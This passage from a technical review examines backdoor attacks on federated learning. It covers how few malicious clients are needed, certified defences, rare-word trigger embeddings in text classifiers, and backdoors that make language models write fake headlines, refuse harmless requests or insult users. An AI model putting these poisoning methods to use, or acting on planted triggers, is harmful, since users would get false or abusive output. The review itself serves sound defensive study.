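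The 15 percent were also the worst-affected clients. Lai and colleagues measured success separately for each client, because many of their tests let clients adapt the global model to their own data, and ranked clients by the sum of clean accuracy and backdoor success rate. On the second dataset, handwritten characters, the backdoor success rate was 98.5 percent for the top 1 percent of clients in this ranking and 31.6 percent for the bottom half. Clients whose data resembled the attacker's were more vulnerable. Averaging over all clients would hide this difference, but reporting only the worst-affected group makes an attack with 0.5 percent malicious clients look more effective than it was against a typical client.

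With 0.1 percent of clients compromised, the attack still worked in many of the tests. On the handwritten characters, though, FedAvg with clipping or added noise held the attack's success rate to 4.55 percent and lowered clean accuracy by 23.8 percent.

The experiments give only modest support to the theorem's main prediction. With 1 percent of clients compromised, the average success rate was 83.3 percent when clients' data differed most and 79.9 percent when it differed least. Under one of the three training methods, the success rate rose slightly as the data became more similar. If the required share of malicious clients fell from over 40 percent to almost nothing as updates scatter, the effect should be larger.

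### Why the existence of backdoors does not give a number

Wang and colleagues studied the more basic question of whether a model can contain a backdoor at all. They proved a result about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gives the wrong answer. If a network has adversarial examples for a chosen set of inputs, then under certain conditions there is a slightly different network that gives the attacker's answers on those inputs without any alteration and answers ordinary inputs as the original does.

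The proof changes the weights W of a single layer by an amount D. For each ordinary input, x stands for the signal that reaches the layer, and the change must have no effect:

D · x = 0

For each chosen input, the change must have the same effect as the adversarial alteration, which shifts the signal by e:

D · x = W · e

These linear equations have a solution if the signals from all the inputs are linearly independent. That is a strong condition, because the layer then needs at least as many units as there are inputs, including ordinary ones. The smallest solution has size at most ε√K / ρ, where ε is the size of the adversarial alteration (elsewhere ε is the malicious share), K is the number of chosen inputs, and ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of signals, which measures how well the layer distinguishes the inputs. A companion bound shows that the change must be large if the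 chosen inputs closely resemble ordinary ones, which is one reason Wang and colleagues prefer rare inputs for their backdoors.

The theorem establishes that a backdoored model exists near the clean one. It doesn't involve clients, rounds or averaging, so it applies equally to a model that one company trains on its own computers. The number of malicious clients needed depends on what it takes to move the global model to the backdoored one and keep it there. Under plain averaging, a single scaled update can cover any distance. If the server limits each update to length C and averages m updates per round, covering a distance L takes at least Lm/C poisoned updates, even if honest clients never pull the model back.

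Wang and colleagues also proved that checking a network for backdoors is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Inspecting the finished model therefore can't reliably make up for a weak aggregation rule.

### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that an attack within stated limits cannot change a given prediction. If the limit is a number of malicious clients, an attacker needs more than that many to change the prediction. Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the proof covers.

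*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves how large a trigger its defense can withstand for a given number of attackers. After each round, the server limits the length of the model's parameter vector and adds random noise. The finished model then classifies each input by a vote among 1,000 noisy copies. If the attack has changed the model only slightly, the noise hides the difference and the vote gives the same result as it would without the attack. For identical attackers, the largest trigger that the proof covers is inversely proportional to their number.

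This proof assumes that the attackers all attack in a single round and train honestly afterwards. It also requires the model's error function to be convex, which rules out deep networks, and Xie and colleagues tested their method on logistic regression. Finally, it assumes a limit on how much the attackers alter their data. In *FLCert*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object that a malicious client can alter its data by any amount, and they put CRFL's certified accuracy at zero when one or more clients are malicious.

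More noise extends CRFL's certificate but reduces accuracy. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) found that CRFL could stop a stronger attack only with so much noise that accuracy fell sharply. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reports a better trade-off. With three attackers among 20 clients (15 percent), its method had a certified accuracy of 76.1 percent, compared with 68.8 percent for CRFL. With four among 10 (40 percent), its method had 73.1 percent and CRFL had 67.5 percent. However, these certificates cover only triggers up to a certain size.

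Ensemble certificates limit the number of malicious clients directly and allow them to send anything. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, have the server train many models, each on a small random group of clients, and let the models vote on every input. A malicious client can corrupt only the models of the groups it belongs to. If f of N clients are malicious and each group has s members, the share of groups with at least one malicious member is

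1 − C(N − f, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b items out of a. In the worst case, every corrupted model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up. The prediction is therefore safe if the leading answer is ahead by more than twice this share.

With 1,000 clients in groups of 10, 20 malicious clients affect about 18 percent of the groups, so a lead of 37 percentage points in the vote is enough. In a test on handwritten digits with 500 models, certified accuracy was 88 percent against 20 malicious clients and fell to zero at 61. Most of that limit follows from the formula, because with 67 malicious clients, more than half of all possible groups contain one, and even a unanimous vote is no longer safe. In a smaller test, models trained on pairs of users recognised the activities of 30 phone users from sensor data, and certified accuracy reached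 zero at nine malicious clients.

*FLCert* improves on this by assigning each client permanently to one group, so that a malicious client can corrupt only one model. The number of malicious clients that a prediction can withstand is then half its lead in votes, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. Withstanding 100 malicious clients therefore requires a lead of about 200 votes, such as 350 to 150. On handwritten digits, with 1,000 clients in 500 groups, certified accuracy against 100 malicious clients (10 percent of the total) was 81 percent. With non-IID data, it was 74 percent at best.

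The guarantee covers backdoors as well as other attacks. Cao and colleagues found similar certified accuracy on inputs with and without a trigger, because a small trigger rarely changes an honestly trained model's prediction.

However, each model learns from very little data, in this case from two clients on average. Using more groups lets the system tolerate more malicious clients but lowers its accuracy even without an attack. A single model trained on all clients is more accurate without an attack, but its certified accuracy drops to zero with one malicious client. The server must also store 500 models and run them all for each prediction. Xie and colleagues cite the need to train hundreds of models as a drawback of the ensemble approach.

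*FLCert* can certify a prediction against at most half as many malicious clients as there are groups, even when the vote is unanimous. The table shows this limit for *FLCert*'s experiments.

| Task | Clients | Groups | Highest certifiable number | Share of all clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 images | 100 | 20 | 10 | 10% |
| Activity from phone sensors | 30 | 15 | 7 | 23% |
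| Next word in Reddit posts | 80,000 | 500 | 250 | 0.3% |

The ceiling depends on the number of models, so if that number stays fixed, the certifiable share of clients shrinks as the population grows. With 500 groups and ten million phones, that share would be 0.0025 percent. Certifying a single prediction against 1 percent of those phones would take at least 200,000 models. The Reddit certificate also applies to one predicted word at a time, so a system that writes whole sentences would need the vote to hold at every word.

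## Experiments on classification with plain averaging

In principle, one malicious client is enough to backdoor a model under plain averaging. Researchers have tested how few are needed in practice mainly on classification, where the model picks one label from a fixed list. They report shares ranging from 20 percent of clients down to 0.1 percent, all on servers without a defence.

### Model poisoning and data poisoning

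In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They spread 50,000 training images unevenly over 100 clients and trained a small version of ResNet-18, an image network, for 100 rounds with 10 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall. Only the attacker had training images of those cars.

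With model poisoning, an attacker who controlled one client (1 percent) got the same high success rate, averaged over the 100 rounds, as a data-poisoning attacker who controlled 20 clients (20 percent). The model-poisoning attacker sent about 10 poisoned updates, compared with about 200 for the data-poisoning attacker. When the trigger was a pattern of pixels added to the image, data poisoning failed completely, but model poisoning still worked.

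The ratio of one to twenty may not hold for a standard server. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' server added up the ten updates of a round and divided by 100, the total number of clients, whereas federated averaging would divide by ten. An update of ordinary length therefore moved the model only a tenth as far as it would under federated averaging. The model-poisoning attacker made up for this by scaling up the update, which a data-poisoning attacker cannot do. Honest updates shrank by the same factor, so backdoors also faded more slowly, and it is unclear which effect was larger. The success rates also rest on only three photographs per backdoor, which the attacker had not trained on and which were rotated and cropped to make 1,000 test images.

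Later experiments had more success with data poisoning. In 2020, Wang and colleagues planted backdoors with data poisoning alone, and they attribute its earlier failures to training on too few examples of the backdoor. In 2022, Yoo and Kwak found that data poisoning worked fairly well on a text task when only 1 percent of clients were malicious. Scaled updates, which had worked so well on images, failed in the same test, and the model learned neither its ordinary task nor the backdoor. Yoo and Kwak suspect that transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, tolerate crude scaling less well. Model poisoning can considerably reduce the number of malicious clients needed, but the attacker has to use a version that suits the model.

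### Inputs that honest clients also have

Bagdasaryan and colleagues helped the attacker by keeping the backdoor images away from honest clients. In 2019, Sun and colleagues removed this advantage, so honest clients could have the same images with the correct label. They trained a small convolutional network on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 3,383 people. Each person was a client with about 100 images, and the server picked 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify the sevens of 30 particular writers as ones.

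Sun and colleagues tracked the backdoor's success in each round and its running average. The attack worked well with 3.3 percent malicious clients, or one poisoned update per round, but was much less effective with 0.33 percent, or one every ten rounds. Each poisoned update was built to replace the whole model, so the attack probably weakened because the nine rounds of honest training between poisoned updates could correct how the model classified the sevens. They concluded that an attacker needs a large number of malicious clients for reasonable success.

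Wang and colleagues disputed this a year later. One of their tests used the same digits, with 3,383 clients and 30 clients per round as before, and the attacker again tried to make the model classify sevens as ones. However, the attacker's sevens came from old Swedish church records, in handwriting styles that EMNIST does not contain, so honest clients had no examples to correct the model.

Their other backdoors also used natural but rare inputs:

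- On CIFAR-10, with 200 clients and 10 per round, a VGG-9 image network had to label aeroplanes in one airline's colours as trucks.
- On ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, with 1,000 clients and 10 per round, a VGG-11 network had to mislabel people in a traditional costume.
- On Sentiment140, a collection of tweets, with 1,948 clients and 10 per round, an LSTM (an older type of text network) had to classify positive tweets about a certain film director as negative.

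Wang and colleagues started from models already trained to 78 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 75 percent on the tweets. They varied the share of malicious clients from 0.5 to 5 percent. With a smaller share, the backdoor took longer to appear, but it still appeared if training ran long enough. They conclude that 0.5 to 1 percent is sufficient. With 200 clients, 0.5 percent is a single client, which the server picks about once every 20 rounds.

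Sun and colleagues' experiment differs from these in more than the rarity of the inputs, so the comparison alone does not show that rarity made the difference. Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of rarity directly. They gave honest clients none, half or 90 percent of the rare examples, correctly labelled, and left the rest to the attacker. On all five tasks, including next-word prediction, the attack weakened as honest clients received more of these examples, though it was still fairly strong when they had half.

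An attacker who relies on natural rare inputs needs fewer clients, but the backdoor seldom matters because few users will ever photograph that airline's planes. Wang and colleagues accept this and argue that the harm would fall mainly on small groups, such as people whose dress or handwriting is unusual in the training data. A trigger can be rare in training and still widely usable if the attacker can insert it into any input, which is easy to do with text.

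### Rare words in text classification

Yoo and Kwak's attack uses rare words as the trigger. They tested it on DistilBERT, a compact version of the language model BERT, with 100 clients, 10 of which took part in each round. The two tasks were sorting messages into 20 topics (20 Newsgroups) and classifying sentences as positive or negative (SST-2). In both, the attacker wanted the model to give any text containing the trigger one chosen label.

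A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. When a client trains on its own texts, it adjusts the embeddings of the words that occur in them and leaves the others almost unchanged. Yoo and Kwak's malicious client first trains normally, then adjusts only the embeddings of its rare trigger words until they push the model towards the chosen label.

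Suppose that client 1 is malicious and changes a trigger word's embedding by Δ₁. The nine honest clients in the round have never seen the word, so their changes to its embedding are close to zero. The average is

(Δ₁ + 0 + … + 0) / 10 = Δ₁ / 10

Averaging shrinks the change without altering its direction, and honest clients do not reverse it in later rounds. The attack barely affects accuracy on clean texts because they don't contain the trigger words.

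Yoo and Kwak tested this explanation by letting the attacker change the embeddings of all words. That attack did worse on both the backdoor and the ordinary task, because the backdoor then depended on embeddings that honest clients were also changing. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had noticed a similar effect in their word-prediction model, where embeddings made up 94 percent of the weights and clients updated only the embeddings of words in their own data. They said this was why backdoors in that model did not show the temporary drop they saw on images.

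The server in these tests did slightly more than average. It used FedOPT, a family of rules that treat the average update as a step for a standard optimisation method, in this case one with momentum. A server with momentum repeats part of each earlier step in every new round. Yoo and Kwak set that part to 0.9, so in the usual form of momentum a single poisoned update eventually moves the trigger's embedding by

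(Δ₁ / 10) · (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = (Δ₁ / 10) · 10 = Δ₁

Server momentum eventually cancels the dilution completely, with about 65 percent of the change arriving within ten rounds. Later honest updates would interfere with this process for most weights, but almost nothing interferes with it for a rare word. Without momentum, the server would keep only a tenth of the change from each poisoned update, so the attacker might need more updates, and therefore more clients, than Yoo and Kwak's results suggest.

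### Gradient ensembling

Honest clients don't change the trigger's embedding, but they keep changing the layers that process it. An embedding that produced the chosen label in round 10 may therefore no longer do so in round 20. Yoo and Kwak's second technique, gradient ensembling, addresses this problem. The malicious client keeps the global models it received in earlier rounds and looks for an embedding that works in several of them, giving more weight to the recent ones. Such an embedding is more likely to work in future versions too.

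The table shows the backdoor success rate in the final round, averaged over five runs for 20 Newsgroups and ten for SST-2. Malicious clients made up 1 percent of all clients for 20 Newsgroups, which ran for 50 rounds, and 0.5 percent for SST-2, which ran for 100. One malicious client took part at a fixed frequency, so each run had about five poisoned updates.

| Task | Clients' data | Rare words only | With gradient ensembling | Gain in points |
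|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | Very uneven | 91.3% | 98.4% | 7.1 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Less uneven | 89.6% | 92.4% | 2.8 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Nearly even | 77.2% | 86.9% | 9.7 |
| SST-2 | Less uneven | 92.8% | 98.2% | 5.4 |
| SST-2 | Nearly even | 98.2% | 99.1% | 0.9 |

Gradient ensembling raised the attack's success rate in all five settings, by up to 9.7 percentage points, and the backdoor also faded less between poisoned updates. But the success rate was already above 75 percent without ensembling, so most of the attack's success comes from the choice of rare words.

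Yoo and Kwak then lowered the share of malicious clients further and doubled the number of rounds. On 20 Newsgroups, the backdoor still reached what they call adequate performance after 100 rounds with 0.3 percent malicious clients, or about three poisoned updates on the fixed schedule. On SST-2, backdoor performance exceeded 90 percent after 200 rounds with 0.1 percent malicious clients, or about two poisoned updates on the same schedule.

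Older attacks did not work well with such long gaps. Yoo and Kwak also tried a distributed attack from 2019, in which each malicious client teaches the model a different part of the trigger. With 1 percent malicious clients on 20 Newsgroups, the backdoor did not last. The attack's inventors had assumed a malicious client in every round or every second round, but here ten rounds passed between poisoned updates.

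### Simple tasks, uneven data and long training

Yoo and Kwak attribute the lower share on SST-2 to a less complex dataset. The difference is smaller than the figures of 0.3 and 0.1 percent suggest, because the SST-2 test ran for twice as many rounds. The attack used three poisoned updates on the twenty-label dataset and two on SST-2. A random guess would also give the attacker's label more often on SST-2, at 50 percent with two labels compared with 5 percent with twenty. Still, a success rate above 90 percent after two poisoned updates is far above chance.

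Sun and colleagues found that a backdoor was harder to plant when it targeted more writers. They varied the number of writers whose sevens the attacker wanted misread from 10 to 50, with a loose limit on the length of updates. They suggest this is because a model of fixed size has to accommodate more exceptions, and because honest clients have more correct examples with which to repair the model.

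Larger models are easier to backdoor. Wang and colleagues found that widening their CIFAR-10 network made it easier to backdoor, while halving its width made it harder. On the tweets, the network was easy to backdoor when its layers had 100 or more units and became harder to backdoor with fewer. Shrinking a model is a poor defence, though, because the smaller models were also worse at their ordinary task.

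Uneven data seem to help the attacker, although the evidence is mixed. On 20 Newsgroups, Yoo and Kwak's success rate with gradient ensembling fell from 98.4 to 86.9 percent as clients' data became more alike. On SST-2, it was nearly 100 percent in both settings, leaving little room for a difference. Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) provide a more recent comparison on images in *FedSurrogate*, a paper on a defence. They simulated 20 clients, four of them malicious, with all 20 taking part in each of 100 rounds, and included tests with plain averaging.

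| Attack under plain averaging | CIFAR-10, uneven data | CIFAR-10, even data | CIFAR-100, uneven data | CIFAR-100, even data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every malicious client uses the full trigger | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98.2% |
| Each malicious client uses a part of the trigger | 46.4% | 21.2% | 34.4% | 26.7% |

Uneven data more than doubled the success rate of the distributed attack on CIFAR-10 and raised it by about eight percentage points on CIFAR-100. The other attack's success rate was close to 100 percent in every setting. So the distribution of data matters most when an attack is barely strong enough to work, which is also the condition that determines the minimum number of malicious clients.

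The same results show that a large share of malicious clients does not guarantee success. In Abacha and colleagues' experiments, the attackers sent 400 poisoned updates in 100 rounds, and the distributed attack still failed on about two thirds of the triggered CIFAR-100 images. Yoo and Kwak's attacker sent two poisoned updates and succeeded on more than 90 percent of the triggered SST-2 sentences.

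Longer training lowers the required share of malicious clients because it gives each one more chances to submit an update. When Yoo and Kwak cut the share on SST-2 from 0.5 to 0.1 percent, they doubled the number of rounds, so the poisoned updates fell only from five to two. They argue that longer runs are realistic because an operator rarely knows when a model has reached its best performance, and a system that receives new data may benefit from further training. The extra rounds help the attacker only if some of the backdoor survives from one poisoned update to the next, as it did in Wang and colleagues' tests.

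### Reported thresholds from 2018 to 2026

The table lists the main results. The numbers of poisoned updates are expected values, except for Neves, who counted them. Where the number of rounds varied or is missing from a paper's main text, the table gives the frequency instead.

| Study | Task and model | Clients (per round) | Attacker | Malicious share | Poisoned updates | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
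| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 2018 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 100 (10) | Model poisoning, inputs only the attacker has | 1% | 10 in 100 rounds | High, mean of all rounds |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 2018 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 100 (10) | Data poisoning, same inputs | 20% | 200 in 100 rounds | Same as with model poisoning at 1% |
| Sun and colleagues, 2019 | EMNIST digits, five-layer network | 3,383 (30) | Model poisoning, inputs honest clients may also have | 3.3% | 1 per round | High, by round and running average |
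| Sun and colleagues, 2019 | EMNIST digits, five-layer network | 3,383 (30) | Same | 0.33% | 1 per 10 rounds | Clearly lower |
| Wang and colleagues, 2020 | CIFAR-10 (VGG-9) and other tasks | 200 (10) for CIFAR-10 | Data or model poisoning, rare inputs | 0.5–5% | 1 per 20 rounds to 1 per 2 rounds for CIFAR-10 | Rises by round, more slowly at low shares |
| Yoo and Kwak, 2022 | 20 Newsgroups, DistilBERT | 100 (10) | Model poisoning, rare words | 1% | 5 in 50 rounds | 87–98%, final round |
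| Yoo and Kwak, 2022 | 20 Newsgroups, DistilBERT | 100 (10) | Same | 0.3% | 3 in 100 rounds | "Adequate", final round |
| Yoo and Kwak, 2022 | SST-2, DistilBERT | 100 (10) | Same | 0.1% | 2 in 200 rounds | Over 90%, final round |
| Neves, 2025 | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 (10) | One client, picked at random | 0.1% | About 15 in 1,000 rounds | 79–97%, end of attack |
| Abacha and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 20 (20) | Three attacks, trigger inserted into images | 20% | 400 in 100 rounds | 46–100% |

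The required share of malicious clients did not fall steadily over these years. The 1 percent reported in 2018 and the 0.3 percent reported in 2022 come from systems of the same size, but the tasks, models and triggers differ. Neves's attacker, with 0.1 percent of clients, needed more poisoned updates than Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attacker expected to send with 1 percent. Neves's attacker could succeed with the smaller share because training lasted ten times as long.

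Many recent papers do not test how few malicious clients an attack needs. In their 2025 benchmark, Dao and colleagues gave the attacker 10 percent of all clients and a window of 300 rounds, which on CIFAR-10 means about 300 poisoned updates. Abacha and colleagues used 20 percent as their standard setting. Such shares are convenient for comparing defences, since the attack has to work before a defence can stop it.

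Among the 2025 papers that tried smaller numbers, *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* tested text classification on reviews from Yelp and the film site IMDB. Its attack had a high success rate on both when 5 percent of clients were malicious. In another test on Yelp, one malicious client took part once every ten rounds for the first 100 rounds, and the success rate approached 100 percent after a few poisoned updates. With ten clients per round, that schedule would correspond to a malicious share of 1 percent. All clients in this test had similar data, so text classifiers can be vulnerable even when data is not uneven across clients. Lai and colleagues used a share of only 0.5 percent on a similar task, but the main success rate they report applies only to the worst-affected clients.

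*DOPA* (2025) limits the attacker to one client that takes part only occasionally, and reports success rates of 70 to 100 percent in most scenarios. Non-IID data pull honest clients' training in different directions. The attack exploits this and searches for a backdoor that works despite those differences. The results are further evidence that one client can be enough, whether the data are mildly or extremely uneven.

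*SADBA* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) lists a minimum malicious share of 1 percent for 100 clients and 0.1 percent for 1,000, which is one client in each case. Unlike the other figures in this section, this minimum is the number of clients needed to launch the attack, whether or not it succeeds. Earlier distributed attacks assign each malicious client one part of the trigger or a combination of parts. With a nine-part trigger, one of these attacks needs nine clients and another needs 510, which is more than some of the simulated systems contain. Feng and colleagues' attack spreads the combinations over however many clients the attacker has, so it can start with one.

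Their success rates come from separate experiments, in which each malicious client attacked in only one round. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the model still gave the attacker's label to 49 percent of images with the trigger 50 rounds after the attack, compared with 31 percent for the older attack that uses all combinations. The 0.1 percent is therefore what is needed to start the attack in a system of 1,000 clients, and is not comparable to Neves's 0.1 percent, which produced a working backdoor.

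## Experiments on text generation, and the comparison with classification

Unlike a classifier, a text generator builds its output word by word, so an attacker can target a single word, a whole sentence or any reply of a certain kind, such as a refusal. The lowest share of malicious clients reported to work ranges from 0.01 percent for a single word to 3 percent for a whole headline. Yoo and Kwak, who needed only 0.1 to 1 percent for classification, concluded from their headline experiment that generation takes more malicious clients. Much of the gap between their two results comes from the length of the training runs, and the other evidence shows no consistent difference between generation and classification.

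### Predicting the next word

Bagdasaryan and colleagues simulated a phone keyboard that suggests the next word. Their clients were 83,293 Reddit users who averaged 247 posts each. The model was an LSTM with 10 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000 words. The server picked 100 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a particular sentence with a chosen word, such as a brand name.

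With model poisoning, an attacker who controlled 0.01 percent of the clients, or about 8, reached a backdoor success rate of 50 percent, averaged over 100 rounds. That is high for this task, since word-prediction models get at most about 20 percent of ordinary next words right. Data poisoning needed far more malicious clients, but the paper's introduction puts the number at 400, or 0.5 percent, while its results section gives 2.5 percent, or about 2,080. Model poisoning therefore cut the number of malicious clients needed by a factor of either 50 or 260, compared with 20 in the image experiment. The word-prediction comparison better represents a standard server, because the server here took an ordinary average of the 100 updates in a round.

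By the formula εmT, eight malicious clients would send an average of only 0.96 poisoned updates in 100 rounds, and in 38 percent of runs the server would never pick any of them. Even if the backdoor worked perfectly from the first poisoned update to the end of the run, its average success over the 100 rounds would be only 36 percent. The paper does not include this calculation, but its figure of 50 percent suggests that the server picked the attacker's clients earlier or more often than expected by chance. With random selection, even a perfect and permanent backdoor would need about 13 malicious clients to average 50 percent. Eight is still the right order of magnitude, because the single-shot experiment in the same paper showed that one poisoned update can be enough.

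This backdoor resembles classification more than text generation. The attacker trains the model only on the last word of the sentence, so the model has to learn one choice among 50,000 words, and the user supplies the earlier words. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe next-word prediction as a stand-in for tasks such as translation and summarisation, but in those tasks the model has to produce the whole text.

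### Generating a headline

Yoo and Kwak also tested the attack on a task with longer output. They trained BART, a language model that reads one text and writes another, to write headlines for news items from the Gigaword collection. The attacker wanted the model to write a fixed nine-word fake headline about a court ruling whenever the input contained the trigger. The malicious clients used the same rare-word method as in the classification tests.

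Yoo and Kwak scored the outputs by exact match, which counts only outputs identical to the attacker's headline, and by ROUGE, which gives partial credit for shared words on a scale from 0 to 1. When 3 percent of clients were malicious, 63 percent of outputs matched exactly and the ROUGE score was 0.81. When 5 percent were malicious, those figures rose to 85 percent and 0.98. They write that the headline attack needed more malicious clients than the classification attack, for which 1 percent had been enough, but they report no headline results below 3 percent.

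Exact match is a stricter test than getting one label right. If a model gets each word right 98 percent of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all nine words right in

0.98⁹ = 83 percent

of cases. By the same calculation, an exact-match rate of 63 percent requires only 95 percent accuracy per word. Judged word by word, the headline backdoor was therefore about as reliable as the classification backdoors, most of which had success rates between 87 and 99 percent.

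Errors in real text generation are not independent, because each word depends on the ones before it. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) observe in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* that once a backdoored model produces the first few words of the attacker's sentence, it completes the rest with high probability. The main difficulty may then be getting the model to start the sentence, which is a single choice, as in classification.

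Yoo and Kwak also print 30 sample outputs, none of which matches the full headline exactly. Eleven lack only its first word, 14 reword the opening, and five continue past its end. Under a strict count, their success rate would be zero, although all of them repeat the attacker's false story. This is hard to reconcile with exact-match rates of 63 and 85 percent, unless the scoring ignored small differences or the samples came from a weaker backdoor. Yoo and Kwak do not state which malicious share produced the samples. A measure based on meaning would better suit an attacker who wants to spread a false story, and it could lower the required share of malicious clients.

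A clean model would practically never write this particular headline, so the backdoor accounts for almost all of the 63 percent exact-match rate. In two-label sentiment classification, a 63 percent success rate would be little better than chance.

### Counting poisoned updates instead of clients

The headline model trained for only 20 rounds, while the classifiers trained for 50 to 200, so a malicious client had far fewer chances to be picked. The table converts the shares of malicious clients into expected numbers of poisoned updates, a calculation that appears in neither paper. Its last column gives the malicious share that would produce the same number of poisoned updates in a run of 100 rounds with 10 clients per round.

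| Backdoor | Malicious share | Rounds | Expected poisoned updates | Equivalent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic label, Yoo and Kwak | 1% | 50 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Topic label, Yoo and Kwak | 0.3% | 100 | 3 | 0.3% |
| Sentiment label, Yoo and Kwak | 0.5% | 100 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Sentiment label, Yoo and Kwak | 0.1% | 200 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Headline, Yoo and Kwak | 3% | 20 | 6 | 0.6% |
| Headline, Yoo and Kwak | 5% | 20 | 10 | 1% |
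| Next word, Bagdasaryan and colleagues | 0.01% | 100 | 1 | 0.1% |

The figures for headlines assume 10 clients per round. Yoo and Kwak state that number for their two classification tasks, but for headlines they write only that they follow the settings of FedNLP, an existing test framework. If 20 clients had taken part per round, the headline attack would have had 12 and 20 poisoned updates instead of 6 and 10.

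The weaker headline attack needed 3 to 30 times the share of malicious clients that classification did, and 1.2 to 3 times as many poisoned updates. The next-word backdoor needed the fewest poisoned updates of all, although it came from a generation task.

Even when the number of poisoned updates is the same, however, the tests differ in how far apart those updates were. In the headline test, a malicious client took part about every second or third round, so the backdoor never had to last long between poisoned updates. In the classification tests, the gaps were 10 to 100 rounds. Spreading six poisoned updates over 100 rounds would give honest clients more time to weaken the headline backdoor between updates, and nobody has tested whether it would survive. In this respect, the conversion may make generation look easier to backdoor than it is.

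The server's rule works in the opposite direction. For headlines, Yoo and Kwak used plain averaging instead of the server momentum in their classification tests. Suppose that a malicious client moves the trigger's embedding to the same target value each time and that honest clients don't change it. Under plain averaging with 10 clients, each poisoned update closes a tenth of the remaining distance. Six updates cover 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 percent, of the distance, and ten cover 65 percent. With momentum, a single update eventually covers all of it. The headline attack may have needed more updates simply because averaging without momentum diluted each one more.

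The models also differed, and BART had to learn to write headlines in the same 20 rounds in which the attacker was planting the backdoor. There are too many differences to conclude from the headline experiment that generation is harder to backdoor. The experiment does show that 3 percent of clients can be enough to make a model write a whole sentence chosen by the attacker, in a short run with plain averaging.

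### Both tasks on the same system

A fair test would require training one model on both text generation and classification, then lowering the share of malicious clients until each backdoor fails. None of these studies did this, but two ran both kinds of task at a fixed share.

Dao and colleagues' benchmark used the same attack, in which malicious clients scale up their updates, on a sentiment classifier and a next-word predictor. The classifier was ALBERT, a compact transformer, and its clients were 660,120 Twitter users, 50 of whom took part in each round. The next-word predictor was an LSTM trained by 83,293 Reddit users, with 100 in each round. Both models had already converged when the attack began. The attacker controlled 10 percent of the clients for 200 rounds, and the attack's success rate stayed above 95 percent on both tasks, including during the 200 rounds after the attack stopped.

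Both backdoors succeeded easily, so we can't tell from this test which one needs fewer clients. With ten percent of clients malicious, about 66,000 Twitter users would send about 1,000 poisoned updates, and about 8,300 Reddit users would send about 2,000. On the Reddit task, that is roughly a thousand times as many malicious clients as Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed for a 50 percent success rate. The large number of poisoned updates may explain why the next-word backdoor lasted, whereas Neves's, planted with about 30 updates, disappeared within 100 rounds.

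The benchmark helps explain why scaled updates failed on DistilBERT in Yoo and Kwak's test. Both models are transformers, but ALBERT's clean accuracy fell by little more than 3 percent at the start of the attack and then recovered. Starting from a converged model probably made the difference, since honest updates are then small and the attacker's model already performs the ordinary task well.

*FedGraph* allows a closer comparison because it uses the same models for classification and generation. It tests three language models with about 7 billion parameters each (LLaMA-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral). Ten clients, up to four of them malicious, fine-tune the models with LoRA, and all ten take part in every round. For classification, the model reads a sentence from SST-2 and writes one word for its sentiment. In one generation task, the attacker tries to make the model refuse harmless requests, and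 in the other, to make it insult the user.

Each cell below shows the success rate without the trigger and then with it, under plain averaging. Both rates are means over the paper's five attacks. The figure in brackets is the increase as a share of the largest possible increase. For example, if 40 percent of inputs produce the attacker's output without the trigger and 70 percent do with it, the increase is 30 of a possible 60 points, or 50 percent.

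| Model | Sentiment label | Refusal | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | 45 → 72% (48%) | 0 → 61% (61%) | 1 → 68% (68%) |
| Qwen2.5 | 37 → 70% (53%) | 0 → 56% (56%) | 5 → 34% (31%) |
| Mistral | 38 → 61% (37%) | 1 → 32% (31%) | 0 → 24% (24%) |

By the usual measure, the success rate with the trigger, classification was the easiest target on all three models. But more than a third of the sentences received the attacker's label even without the trigger, presumably because many of them actually had the sentiment the attacker chose. After adjusting for this, generation was easier to backdoor than classification on LLaMA-2 and harder on Mistral. On Qwen2.5, backdoors that produced refusals did slightly better than classification backdoors, and those that produced insults did much worse. The choice of model and the kind of reply mattered at least as much as whether the task was classification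 or generation. Each success rate is based on about 100 test inputs, so small differences in the table mean little.

These results come from a high malicious share, and *FedGraph*'s test with fewer compromised clients suggests that a much lower share would have failed. In that test, the success rate became high only when three of the ten clients were compromised. That 30 percent is far above the 3 percent in Yoo and Kwak's main test, but *FedGraph*'s attack was weaker. Its malicious clients poisoned half of their data and scaled up their updates only slightly, whereas Yoo and Kwak's attacker optimised the trigger's embedding directly.

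Plain averaging also left the models performing poorly on the main task, where *FedGraph* reports a perplexity of more than 255,000. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, and this value exceeds the vocabulary size of all three models. The backdoor results may not hold for a model that still writes well.

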